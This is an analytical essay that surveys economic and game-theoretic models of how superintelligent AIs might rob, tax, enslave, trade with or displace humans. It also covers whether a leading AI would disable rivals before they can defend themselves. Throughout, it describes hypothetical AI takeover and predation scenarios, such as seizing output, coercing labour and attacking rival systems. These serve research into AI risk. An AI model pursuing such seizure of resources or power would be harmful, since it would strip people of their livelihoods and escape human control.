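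The villagers protected themselves by having little to steal. They left the rubber and wax in the forest until a trader paid in advance, and then took months or even years to deliver. The trader usually paid in goods such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which the villagers used up before he could take them back. Once he had paid, he needed his debtors alive and had a reason to stop other caravans from robbing them. By the end of the century, the interior was exporting nearly $4 million worth of legitimate goods a year through Angola alone.

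This defense worked badly against raiders who wanted to capture people, because villagers could leave rubber unharvested but had no similar way to withhold themselves. Leeson finds that the records rarely mention such credit in the first half of the nineteenth century. It became common as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves, after Angola's slave trade was abolished in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858.

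Villages that held their wealth in slaves and livestock also remained exposed to raids by impatient caravans. The villages demanded tribute from peaceful traders, which helped cover their losses to raiders.

### A single encounter with an ASI

In Thompson's version of this defense, the ASI gets only one chance to take from people, who move first and produce either a large stock of zinc or just enough for themselves. If the ASI finds a large stock, it steals it. If it finds very little, it can do one of three things:

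- steal what there is, which brings it $s_a$
- ignore people and use its effort elsewhere, which brings it $I_a$
- pay now for zinc that people will produce later

The zinc is worth $E_a$ on delivery. Because the ASI has to wait, the purchase is worth only $\beta E_a$ today, where $\beta$ is its discount factor over the delay. Thompson assumes that stealing next to nothing is worth less than ignoring people, so the ASI pays if

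$$\beta \ge \frac{I_a}{E_a}.$$

Suppose the zinc is worth 50 on delivery and the ASI could earn 30 by doing something else. The ASI does not rob people, whatever its $\beta$ is. It pays them in advance if $\beta$ is at least 0.6, and otherwise leaves them alone to live on what they produce for themselves.

Thompson concludes that people always deliver what they promised, because the ASI would otherwise seize what little they own. But his payoffs leave out the effort people save by breaking their promise. If mining the zinc takes effort they value at 10, and they own only 5 worth taking, they do better to keep the payment and mine nothing. An ASI that foresees this will not pay unless it can make a harsher threat than seizing their property. In one of Leeson's cases, for example, a trader whose debtor could not repay him seized ten men and ten goats from the chief.

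If the ASI has only one chance because many ASIs each have a weak hold on the same zinc, one ASI could pay for the zinc and another could steal it as soon as people had mined it. Leeson thought caravans could seldom steal goods this way, because they would have to know when the goods were ready and would risk retaliation from the trader who had paid. An ASI could probably find out easily when the zinc was ready, so only the fear of retaliation would protect the buyer.

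### Whether people do worse at each step

Thompson's ranking of the four cases fails mainly because a patient ASI that pays in advance gives people the full value of trade. His payoffs for people show this and the other differences between the cases:

| Situation | If the ASI is patient | If the ASI is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | $E_h$ | $E_h$ |
| People can flee to a rival | $-h_h$ each period | $-H_h$ once, then $-f_h$ each period |
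| People cannot flee | $-h_h$ each period | $-H_h$ each period |
| The ASI has one encounter with people | $E_h$ | $i_h$ |

The first row assumes that the threat of punishment is credible. People gain $E_h$ from trade, which is their best outcome in every game. They get $i_h$ when they produce only for themselves and the ASI ignores them, an outcome Thompson ranks above being robbed.

The worst result is in the third row, where an impatient ASI robs trapped people forever. The second and third rows also show where exit helps. Under an impatient ASI, people who can flee can go somewhere better after the first theft. Under a patient one, exit helps only by reducing the amount taken, $h_h$. Thompson uses the same symbol for this amount in both games.

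His ranking would be easier to defend if the ASI could dictate the price. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could in principle pay villagers only slightly more than they would get by producing for themselves. A single ASI could do the same, which would leave people just above $i_h$ instead of at $E_h$.

Competition among buyers can prevent this even if the sellers never move. One European traveler complained that villagers with regular access to coastal trade already had plenty of cloth, and either refused to sell or asked more than his party could afford. A second ASI could help trapped miners in the same way if it could buy their zinc without the first one seizing it.

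### Enslavement

Taxation and payment in advance restrain an ASI only if people can decide how much to produce, and an ASI might instead force them to work. Thompson treats enslavement as another case of a ruler with a stake in total output. A patient ASI would give its slaves food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract over time. It would also avoid torture that made them less productive, so he concludes that self-interest provides "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

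This protects people only from cruelty that reduces the ASI's output. The ASI would still gain from cruelty that made people work harder, and from neglecting anyone who consumed more than they produced, such as many of the old and the sick.

Force also weakens the other defenses. If people must work however little they keep, output falls less as the ASI takes more, so it does best by taking closer to everything above subsistence. People also cannot insist on being paid first, because they cannot refuse to work.

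Olson explains that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own needs to make guarding him worthwhile. The effort of guarding captives has limited slavery among people, but it might be very small for an ASI that could watch millions of workers at once.

### Whether a secure ruler is better than none

Thompson, like Olson, holds that people fare better under a secure ruler than under bandits with no lasting stake in them. In Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), however, a state run for its rulers' benefit can leave people with lower output and welfare than either organized banditry or anarchy. The state may provide useful services, but it chooses those that raise revenue, and people can end up worse off once it has adjusted their taxes.

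Skaperdas gives a numerical example of how a ruler can make people poorer. Each producer spends a share *x* of his time guarding his output and the rest producing it. Without a ruler, he keeps a share *x* of what he produces and bandits take the remainder. His income is *x*(1 − *x*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when he spends half his time guarding.

A ruler who hires guards can eliminate banditry and raise total output by 60 percent. If he is no better than the bandits at taking from producers, the producers' income stays at 1/4 and the ruler keeps the entire gain. If he is better, so that producers who spend a share *x* of their time protecting their output keep only *x*² of it, their income falls to 4/27, or about 0.15. They also produce less, because they spend two-thirds of their time on protection.

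An ASI would presumably be far better than any human ruler at taking what people produce. If people could keep only *x*¹⁰ of their output from it, by the same calculation they would end up with about 0.035, one-seventh of what they had without a ruler.

Grossman (2002), in *Make us a king*, reaches a more favorable conclusion. In his model people choose to be either producers or robbers, and θ measures how effective robbery is in anarchy. Each person in anarchy ends up with 1/(1 + θ)² of what they could have if nobody robbed or had to guard against robbery, which is one-quarter when θ is 1 and one-sixteenth when θ is 3. If robbery is effective enough, everyone is better off under a king who suppresses it, even though he taxes people to benefit a ruling elite.

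Part of the reason is that Grossman's king cannot tax as heavily as he likes, because producers who are taxed too much can become robbers instead. The more effective robbery is, the less the king can take. His subjects can escape the tax by changing occupation, even though they cannot leave the country. An ASI that could catch every robber would remove that option, and so remove the limit on taxation that makes Grossman's king better than anarchy.

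## Models of whether rivals arise and whether they fight

Thompson's argument about exit assumes that a second ASI exists which the first cannot overpower, and that the two compete for people by taking less from them. But the first ASI might disable each rival before that rival can defend itself. ASIs that survive side by side might instead fight over people, as medieval lords did.

### A race between attack and defense

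The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the rise of rivals as a race. The first AI system powerful enough to shape the future has a reason to disable any other system that could later stand in its way, so it prepares an attack as soon as it can. The second system expects this and prepares a defense. In their lag-attack-defense model, the result depends on three lengths of time:

- the attack time, $AT$, which the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack
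- the lag, $LT$, by which the second system's development trails the first's
- the defense time, $DT$, which the second system needs to prepare a defense

The first system ends up alone if

$$AT < LT + DT.$$

Suppose the attack takes 10 days and the second system lags by 6. If its defense takes 3 days, the defense is ready on day 9 and both systems survive. If it takes 5 days, the defense is ready on day 11, a day too late.

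The model assumes that both systems need equally long before they can attack or defend at all, so this time does not affect the comparison. Nick Bostrom had argued that changes in the pace of this early development also matter, because if progress starts slowly and then speeds up, a project with a six-month lead could become fully superintelligent before its nearest competitor reaches the fast stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this would matter if the success of an attack depended on each side's capabilities and not just on who was ready first.

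To get probabilities from the model, they imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defense to take only days. That person might judge the six possible orderings as follows:

| Order, longest first | Assumed probability | Does one system end up alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
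| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first system always wins if either the lag or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time. This happens in four of the six possible orderings of the three times, and the probabilities of those four add up to 0.92. The probability of a single winner is at least that high, because the other two orderings can also end with one winner.

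Other inputs give the opposite answer. If the attack takes 30 days on average, the lag is 15 and the defense takes 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, the probability of a single winner is only about 0.003. With an average lag of 30 days, it would be about 0.75. All these inputs are assumptions, so neither 0.92 nor 0.003 is a forecast.

Thompson's argument also requires more than the kind of survival this model describes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mainly have cyberattacks in mind, and a successful defense protects the AI system itself. An ASI could keep its own computers safe and still be unable to hold a region where miners could take refuge.

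### What the inputs depend on

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than either the defense or the lag, which would favor a single winner. They expect slow defenses because of research on cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, and each side finds one, the chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only 1 percent. Even if each side finds 90, the attacker almost certainly knows of one that the defender has missed. The defender gains the advantage only after finding nearly all of them. An ASI may be able to do that with its own software, so greater skill on both sides could eventually help the defender more.

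The lag depends partly on how many projects are trying to build such systems, because more projects leave smaller gaps between them. It also depends on whether progress is smooth, since a sudden leap can put one project far ahead of even close competitors. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers several ASIs more likely than one, citing small gaps between competitors, physical limits on expanding hardware, and diminishing returns to intelligence. All three would make it hard for a leader to pull away before others caught up.

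A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Let $V$ be the value to it of winning, $F$ the value of attacking and failing, and $N$ the value of leaving the rival alone. It attacks if its estimated chance of winning is greater than

$$\frac{N-F}{V-F}.$$

If winning is worth 100, peace 50 and a failed attack 40, a 17 percent chance of winning is enough to make attacking worthwhile for the leader. If a failed attack would bring retaliation or end valuable trade, making it worth 0, the leader needs a chance of more than 50 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker. They also suggest keeping each system unsure whether it is in the lead, because a system that may be behind has more to gain from defending itself.

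Having more rivals also discourages attacks. If the outcomes were independent, a leader with a 92 percent chance of beating each of five rivals separately would have only a 66 percent chance of beating them all. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks.

### Fear of its own creations

An ASI's own growth might also create a rival. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Gans (2017), begins with a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI system whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which is stronger than every person, takes all the resources. If it first has to spend resources to become strong, it still takes everything as long as each increase in strength uses fewer resources than it then allows the AI to seize.

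Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI system can improve itself only by building other, specialized systems, and it can gain power only through a system built for that purpose. The paper-clip maker therefore has the same problem that people had when they built it. A system designed to gain power would become stronger than its maker and take its resources. The paper-clip maker foresees this and never switches such a system on. It builds research systems instead, because they can't take its resources, and gets its metal by trade.

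One objection is that the paper-clip maker could program the new system to hand over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the new system could never be certain its job was finished. If it switched itself off, it could not come back when needed, so it would have a reason to stay on and keep gathering power.

Gans leaves open whether an AI system could instead improve itself directly and keep its original goal. If it could, his argument would fail and the system would again take everything. Making exact copies might also avoid the problem, since in his model a system is at risk from one it creates only if their goals differ.

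Rivals also weaken the argument. Gans's paper-clip maker chooses between some paper clips and none. If another ASI is about to destroy it, it will get none anyway, so switching on a dangerous ally becomes worth the risk. But if a leading ASI does hold back because it fears its creations, it will take longer to prepare an attack, and competitors will have more time to catch up.

### Would several ASIs be safer than one?

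Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with many ASIs than with one. If each new ASI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, there is a 10 percent chance that a single prevailing ASI would be on people's side. If a hundred survive, about ten should be, and those ten might protect people from the rest. People might also gain some influence by joining a coalition of ASIs, as small states do in international politics.

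The first reason does not apply in Thompson's case, where no ASI cares about people. It also depends on each ASI's values being independent of the others', but a hundred ASIs might share the same fault if their developers all used the same flawed training method. The second reason applies only if people have something that a coalition wants.

More projects would shorten the lag and so make several ASIs more likely. But they would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems, or to detect and disable dangerous ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that encouraging more projects would make people safer overall. They also warn that several ASIs might fight each other for a long time, with people as a "civilian casualty". If such wars were likely enough, a single ASI could be safer.

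### Lords who fight over peasants

Konrad and Skaperdas built their model of protection to explain why rulers who compete by force do so little for their subjects. Skaperdas later simplified it into the example above, in which a producer without a ruler spends half his time guarding his output and ends up with 0.25. A population of 1,000 makes the effect of rival rulers easy to follow.

Without a ruler, people become bandits until robbery yields no more than production, which happens when there are 500 bandits and 500 producers. Each producer makes half a unit, so total output is 250 units.

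As before, a single ruler can end banditry by hiring guards and keep the whole gain. Guards protect a share of output equal to the square root of the number of guards per producer. With one guard for every four producers, guards protect half the output and producers protect the other half themselves. The ruler takes the half that his guards protect, or 200 of the 400 units produced. He pays 200 guards 0.25 units each and keeps 150.

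That profit attracts other rulers, and now each of them needs warriors as well as guards. The warriors keep other rulers out and the peasants in. Each ruler's share of the producers equals his share of all the warriors, and he hires more until the tribute they would win for him no longer covers their pay. Skaperdas's formulas give these results, not counting the rulers themselves in the population:

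| Rulers | Producers | Guards | Warriors | Bandits | Total output | Rulers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 250 | – |
| One | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 150 |
| Two | 571 | 143 | 286 | 0 | 286 | 36 |
| Three | 522 | 130 | 348 | 0 | 261 | 11 |
| Four | 500 | 125 | 375 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

With four rulers, the contest uses up the whole gain from getting rid of bandits. Once again, half the population produces nothing, and a fifth ruler would lose money. Producers earn 0.25 in every row, so they gain nothing from having one ruler or several.

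In the earlier examples of exit, a second ASI could reduce people's losses because it could attract them only by offering better terms. Konrad and Skaperdas assume that peasants cannot leave for another lord. They also argue that a lord's promise of lower tribute would not be believable, since what he takes depends on how well his subjects can resist him. So he spends on warriors what he might otherwise offer newcomers.

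Producers would be better off if they could organize their own protection and owe nothing to a lord. Konrad and Skaperdas found that such communities do poorly among armed rulers. They have to stay small, because in a large group each member is tempted to leave the work of protection to others. They must also defend their independence, which takes half of each member's time with two lords nearby and three-quarters with four. In every example Konrad and Skaperdas tried, members ended up worse off than a lord's peasants. People who hoped to stay independent of several warring ASIs would face a much larger gap in strength than these communities do.

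ASIs would probably use machines to fight, so fighting would use up metal, energy and computing power instead of people's working time. This could lead ASIs to take more. In the earlier example, an ASI skimmed instead of taking everything if its discount factor was at least 0.67. If an arms race makes this year's zinc twice as valuable to it as zinc in later years, the threshold rises to 0.80. An ASI with a discount factor of 0.75 would then skim in peacetime but take everything at the start of an arms race.

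### Warlords and buried wealth

How much rulers waste on fighting depends on which rivals they can attack. *Warlord Competition* (Skaperdas, 2002) compares warlords who can attack only their neighbors with warlords who all fight over the same prize. The warlords take a fixed share of what producers make and also compete for income that doesn't depend on local producers, such as money from oil, diamonds or foreign aid.

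Warlords who can attack only their neighbors spend half of their takings on warriors, however many warlords there are. If every warlord can attack every other, five warlords spend four-fifths of their takings on warriors, and ten spend nine-tenths.

The outside income makes matters worse, because it draws people away from production and into the fight. Suppose five warlords take 40 percent of each producer's output, and 1,000 people choose between producing one unit each and becoming warriors for the same income that a producer keeps. Skaperdas's formulas then give these numbers of producers:

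| Outside income | Producers if warlords fight only neighbors | Producers in a free-for-all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 652 |
| 300 | 563 | 391 |
| 750 | 281 | 0 |

In a free-for-all, the first 300 units of outside income raise the area's total income by only 39, because 261 people stop producing. When outside income reaches 750 units, nobody produces anything.

ASIs may be closer to the free-for-all. Human armies weaken as they move away from home, which makes distant countries less likely to fight each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a war between AI systems and people, and the same would be true of ASIs that attacked each other through computer networks. Ore that machines could mine and sunlight they could collect would have the same role as diamonds. The more of this wealth there was compared with what people produce, the more an ASI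 would gain from seizing territory and the less from attracting miners.

### When rivals stop fighting

Rulers with armies do not have to fight, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over and both sides can do better by dividing it according to their strength. In Goldstein's example, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the prize. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the prize to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than that.

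Even under such a peace, each side must pay for an army to back up its claim. But the more destructive a war would be, the less an extra warrior is worth in negotiations. In Skaperdas's warlord model, if war would destroy half the prize, each side hires half as many warriors as it would if war destroyed nothing.

An advantage for defenders also helps. With four rulers in the population of 1,000, suppose we halve the exponent in Skaperdas's formula, which measures how effective extra warriors are at winning territory. The number of warriors falls from 375 to 231, and output rises from 250 to 308.

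Rulers can also invest in trust. After decades of fighting, the leading clans of medieval Genoa paid for an outside official, the *podestà*, to police the city. They hired a new one every year and limited his power so that he could not usefully side with one clan against the others. In Skaperdas's model, an agreement among four rulers can fix half of each ruler's share of the producers and leave the other half to be decided by force. This raises output by as much as halving the effectiveness of fighting would. If the agreement fixes the shares completely, the rulers need no warriors and output returns to 400.

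However, the rulers keep all the additional output, and producers still earn 0.25. Peace helps producers only if it also opens the borders, and ASIs that trusted each other enough to stop fighting might also agree not to take in each other's people.

### Why they might fail to make peace

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, each expects to get 56 percent of the prize by fighting. No division can give both that much. If war would destroy 40 percent, each expects only 42 percent, and they can make a deal despite their disagreement.

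Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between AI systems and people because tests of AI capabilities are a poor guide to success in war, the systems' reasoning is hard to interpret, and the two sides have never fought. Each side also has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. Two ASIs might understand each other better than people understand either of them, but they would also lack a record of past wars and have the same reasons to bluff.

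Rapid growth can give a declining ASI a different reason to attack. Suppose two ASIs are equally strong this year, but one is growing so fast that the other's chance of winning a war will fall to 20 percent next year. War destroys a fifth of one year's combined income, and the winner keeps everything from then on. Over this year and the next ten, the declining ASI can expect 5.4 years of combined income if it fights now. If it waits, the rising ASI can expect 7.8 of the following ten years' income from a war, so the rising ASI will leave it at most 2.2. Even if the rising ASI also handed over all of this year's income, the declining ASI would get only about 3.2 by waiting, so it attacks.

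The rising ASI could promise to remain generous, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the same problem between a leader and a laggard. The laggard has little reason to make concessions if the leader will still gain by attacking afterward. They acknowledge that large benefits from trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement.

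Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, can also lead to war. Economists often expect patient rivals to cooperate because each fears losing the future benefits of doing so. Skaperdas points out that patient rivals may fight instead if a victory today would weaken or eliminate a rival for good, because the winner could then collect more for many years and may no longer need such a large army.

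Suppose two ASIs divide 100 units a year equally, and each spends 20 of its 50 on arms. A war would destroy 40 units this year, but the winner would collect 100 a year after that and need no arms. If each is equally likely to win, each expects 10 units this year from war and 50 in each later year, compared with 30 every year in peace. An ASI with a discount factor above 0.5 therefore prefers war. With these numbers, any ASI patient enough to spare its people, meaning one above the 0.67 threshold for skimming, would also attack its neighbor.

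The two conditions can both hold. If each ASI could keep the peace by spending only 5 units a year on arms, war would benefit only an ASI with a discount factor above 0.8. ASIs with discount factors between 0.67 and 0.8 would then skim and also leave each other alone. Thompson's argument about exit therefore works best where defense takes few resources.

### People in the way

A war between ASIs could kill people whom neither side meant to harm. Goldstein notes that data centers may be in cities, so an attack on an AI system could cause massive civilian casualties. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has civilians to lose. Goldstein fears that AI systems would have nothing comparable to protect in a war against people, which would make it hard to agree on limits like sparing cities.

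Two ASIs would be more alike, since each would have data centers, power plants and perhaps a population of miners. Each could therefore offer to spare the other's if its own were spared. But they would value the miners only for their output. An attacker that expected to capture a region would want the miners there alive, but it could gain by killing them if it expected only to weaken its rival.

The ASI that ruled the region could also become more dangerous. If it expected to lose the mines soon, it would have little reason to hold back, and it might wreck them to keep them from its rival. People would have the most reason to flee just as both armies were closing the border.

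## Economic arguments over whether a superintelligence would need human output

The miners' threat to leave works only if the ASI is worse off without them. Most of the calculations so far assume this. Economists who expect an ASI to keep wanting human work usually cite comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything.

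### Comparative advantage

In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib explains the principle using the example of a tax lawyer who charges clients $2,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while a tax preparer who charges $300 an hour would need a full hour. She would lose $1,000 in fees by doing them herself, so she saves $700 by hiring the preparer.

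The same can hold for an ASI that is better than people at everything. Suppose each of its computers, with the machinery it controls, can spend the day on either mining or research:

| | Zinc per day | Or research per day | Research given up per kg of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ASI computer | 10 kg | 100 units | 10 units |
| One miner | 1 kg | 1 unit | 1 unit |

If the ASI gave 4 units of research for each kilogram, 100 miners could sell it 100 kg a day. That would free ten computers to produce 1,000 units of research, of which the ASI would give the miners 400. The miners could have produced only 100 units by themselves.

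Thompson uses comparative advantage in a footnote to explain why an ASI would leave zinc mining to people even if it could mine better than they can, because its processing power might be better used for interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. But his ASI takes zinc instead of buying it. In the example, a kilogram is worth 10 units of research to the ASI whether it pays 4 for it or nothing. Comparative advantage can explain why the ASI wants miners to keep working, but not why it would pay them.

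The value of human miners' work to a superintelligence depends on whether its research or its mining improves faster. If its research output rises tenfold and its mining doesn't improve, the value of a kilogram of zinc rises from 10 units of research to 100. If its mining improves faster than its research, the miners' work loses value. Salib imagines an AI that cares most about finding prime numbers. The better it gets at finding them, the more primes it gives up by using a computer chip to sweep its server racks, and the longer it will pay a person to sweep them.

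### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this kind of trade could support peace between humans and AIs. They mainly consider AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but could not be sure of winning a war. Because the law treats an AI as property, its owner may delete it, and it cannot hold anyone to a promise. In their illustration, humans and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better to attack, whatever the other does.

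"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts that enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for the design of a vaccine. If each exchange gives each side 3 units of value, and a surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000, then 1,667 exchanges are worth more to either side than attacking.

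Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. This is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. Trading is better only if the discount factor is at least 0.9994, which is plausible if the two sides make thousands of exchanges a day. Even then, war is still possible, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

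They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In both cases, neither side could easily replace the other and take over its land.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AIs weaker than Thompson's ASI. They accept that a very powerful system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, and they concede that their proposal fails once people have nothing to offer. People could sell land and metals to the ASI, but only until it had bought what it wanted.

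### Why people do not trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), writing on the AI Impacts blog, disputes the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks behind walls and protecting crops from other insects. By her estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and for $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour. We can't make this deal because we have no way to tell ants what we want or what we would pay, whereas a superintelligence could talk to us.

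Grace points out that even simple communication would be valuable. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. Similarly, people could at least save an ASI the effort of removing them.

Filan objects that explaining a job to a person might take an ASI more effort than doing it. For example, its server racks might be so finely tuned that a sweeper would have to learn which parts to touch and with which broom. Salib agrees that this can prevent trade. Grace also concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can reach places that we can't, while AI may one day do everything people do.

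Her price for ant labor is low partly because ants use very little that we want. When ants get in our way, as in a kitchen, we often kill them. People use a lot of land and energy that a superintelligence might want.

### Trading with people or taking their land

The theory of comparative advantage shows that two sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't compare trade with seizing the other side's resources. Suppose the land and energy that support one miner, who produces 1 kg of zinc a day, could instead run machines that produce 3 kg. Even if the miner gave a superintelligence all his zinc and asked only to keep the land and energy he lives on, it would get 2 kg a day less than if it seized them and ran the machines.

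Thompson's point about computing time matters here, because the machines need computers to run them, and those computers could be doing something else:

| Use of the land and energy | Zinc per day | Value of the computing time, in zinc | Net gain to the ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1 kg | 0 | 1 kg |
| Machines, computing plentiful | 3 kg | 0.5 kg | 2.5 kg |
| Machines, computing scarce | 3 kg | 2.5 kg | 0.5 kg |

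The ASI keeps the miner if the computing time is worth more than 2 kg a day. If it is worth only 0.5 kg, replacing him brings an extra 1.5 kg a day. Machines that take the equivalent of 600 kg to build would then recover that amount in 400 days. In this case, a more patient ASI is more willing to replace him.

Much therefore depends on how long computing time stays scarce. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI Alignment Through Comparative Advantage* points out that a person can do only so much work, while an AI has no fixed size. An ASI that wants more computing time can build more computers. These need land and energy, so it might want the miner's plot for a data center even if it had no use for the zinc.

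Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives reasons to expect computing power to remain scarce. Transistor gates are now about 48 nanometers apart, and the smallest possible gate, one carbon atom wide, would measure about 0.34 nanometers, which leaves room for only about a 140-fold increase in density. The article also lists land and electricity among the limits. A shortage of chips would make human workers more valuable, but a shortage of land or power would make a superintelligence more tempted to get rid of them.

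If the ASI would rather have the miner's plot of land than the miner, it gains when he leaves, so threatening to leave gives him no leverage. A second ASI with the same preference would not admit him, because he would use land there too. The two ASIs would compete for territory, which people can't take with them, rather than for people.

### Wages below the cost of food

People may be unable to live on what they earn even when trade continues. Suppose the ASI improves its machinery until one computer can mine 80 kg of zinc a day, while its research output stays at 100 units. The ASI now gives up 1.25 units of research for each kilogram it mines, while the miner still gives up 1, so he keeps his comparative advantage. But the ASI will pay him at most 1.25 units for the kilogram he mines in a day. If a day's food costs 2 units, he starves even though both sides gain from the trade.

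Salib accepts that a large surplus of workers could push wages almost to zero. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares human workers to horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. *AGI* stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any work a person can. In the model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), superintelligent agents bring no economic benefit to weaker ones in any equilibrium.

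*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues instead that human labor will still have value, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialize in different work, and because the people who own AIs will spend their new wealth on things that other people make. But it grants that comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that covers food.

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, in *Discussion* (2025), give the example of sports, where human struggle is part of the contest's value. That value depends on human customers, who could keep paying for such work if an ASI left them alone. But an ASI that wanted only paper clips would have no use for sports, and would lose nothing if all the athletes moved to another jurisdiction.

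Similarly, an ASI that takes instead of paying has a reason to feed the miner only if his zinc is worth more to it than the food, and in the example above it isn't.

### The cost of replacing a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. In the long run, no wage $W$ can exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker:

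$$W \le A \times \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amount of computing power that can do the job, and $A$ is what each unit of it could produce elsewhere. If replacing a miner takes 50 units and each could earn $2 a day in other work, the miner can't earn more than $100 a day, because above that it would be cheaper to replace him.

Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all bottleneck work, meaning work that must increase for the economy to keep growing, sometimes alongside people. Ricardo's principle might suggest that AI should leave some of this work entirely to people, but that cannot last. If paper clips need zinc and the miners can produce only 100 kg a day, the ASI can't expand its output without limit unless it also mines zinc. Once it produces 10,000 kg a day, the miners' 100 kg is worth only the computing time it saves. People may keep doing other work, perhaps crafts or hospitality,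 because the economy can grow without more of it.

One argument is that people's work would keep some value because a superintelligence would always have something else to do with its computers. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading this as a formal version of the argument about ants.

The value of human work may become very small compared with the whole economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. A 2023 estimate put the total capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He also cites a possible long-run figure of 10⁵⁴. At that level, all human brains could supply only a negligible part of the total, and labor's share of income would approach zero. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us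 stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed".

Even if human output is a tiny share of an ASI's total, that alone does not remove its reason for restraint. Suppose the ASI mines 9,900 kg of zinc a day itself, whatever happens to the human miners. That zinc adds the same amount to its payoff whether it steals from the miners, skims their output or collects after people have fled. The differences between those payoffs stay the same, so the ASI needs no more patience than before to choose restraint. Restraint fails if the ASI has a better use for the miners' land, or if dealing with people costs it more than their zinc is worth.

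Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the land and energy the zone would need are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that people would gain as landowners if the price of land rose.

Neil Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They warn that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into political power, and workers might then stop receiving the full value of what they produce. An ASI strong enough to seize land would be a more basic problem, because people could not keep the zone or the income from rising land prices.

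*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes checking AI's work as a human role that might last longer than most, because unchecked work exposes its users to liability. But as AI improves, only a shrinking group of top experts will be able to do the checking. An ASI that no court could punish would also not need human checking to limit its liability.

### Rulers who live on oil

Some rulers already get most of their income from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists use the term *resource curse* for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and slower growth than their wealth would suggest. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have a similar effect, because governments and companies that earn their income from AI would have less reason to invest in people.

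*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, citizens lose the power that came with them.

Oil income can deter a ruler from investing in his population even when the investment would raise just as much tax as it would without oil. Suppose a ruler collects 25 a year in taxes, and a school would raise this to 30 but also increase the chance that people overthrow him by 3 percentage points. Counting only one year's income, the added risk costs him 0.9, which is less than the 5 he gains in tax, so he builds the school. If he also receives 200 a year from oil, the same risk costs him 6.9, which is more than he gains, so he doesn't build it.

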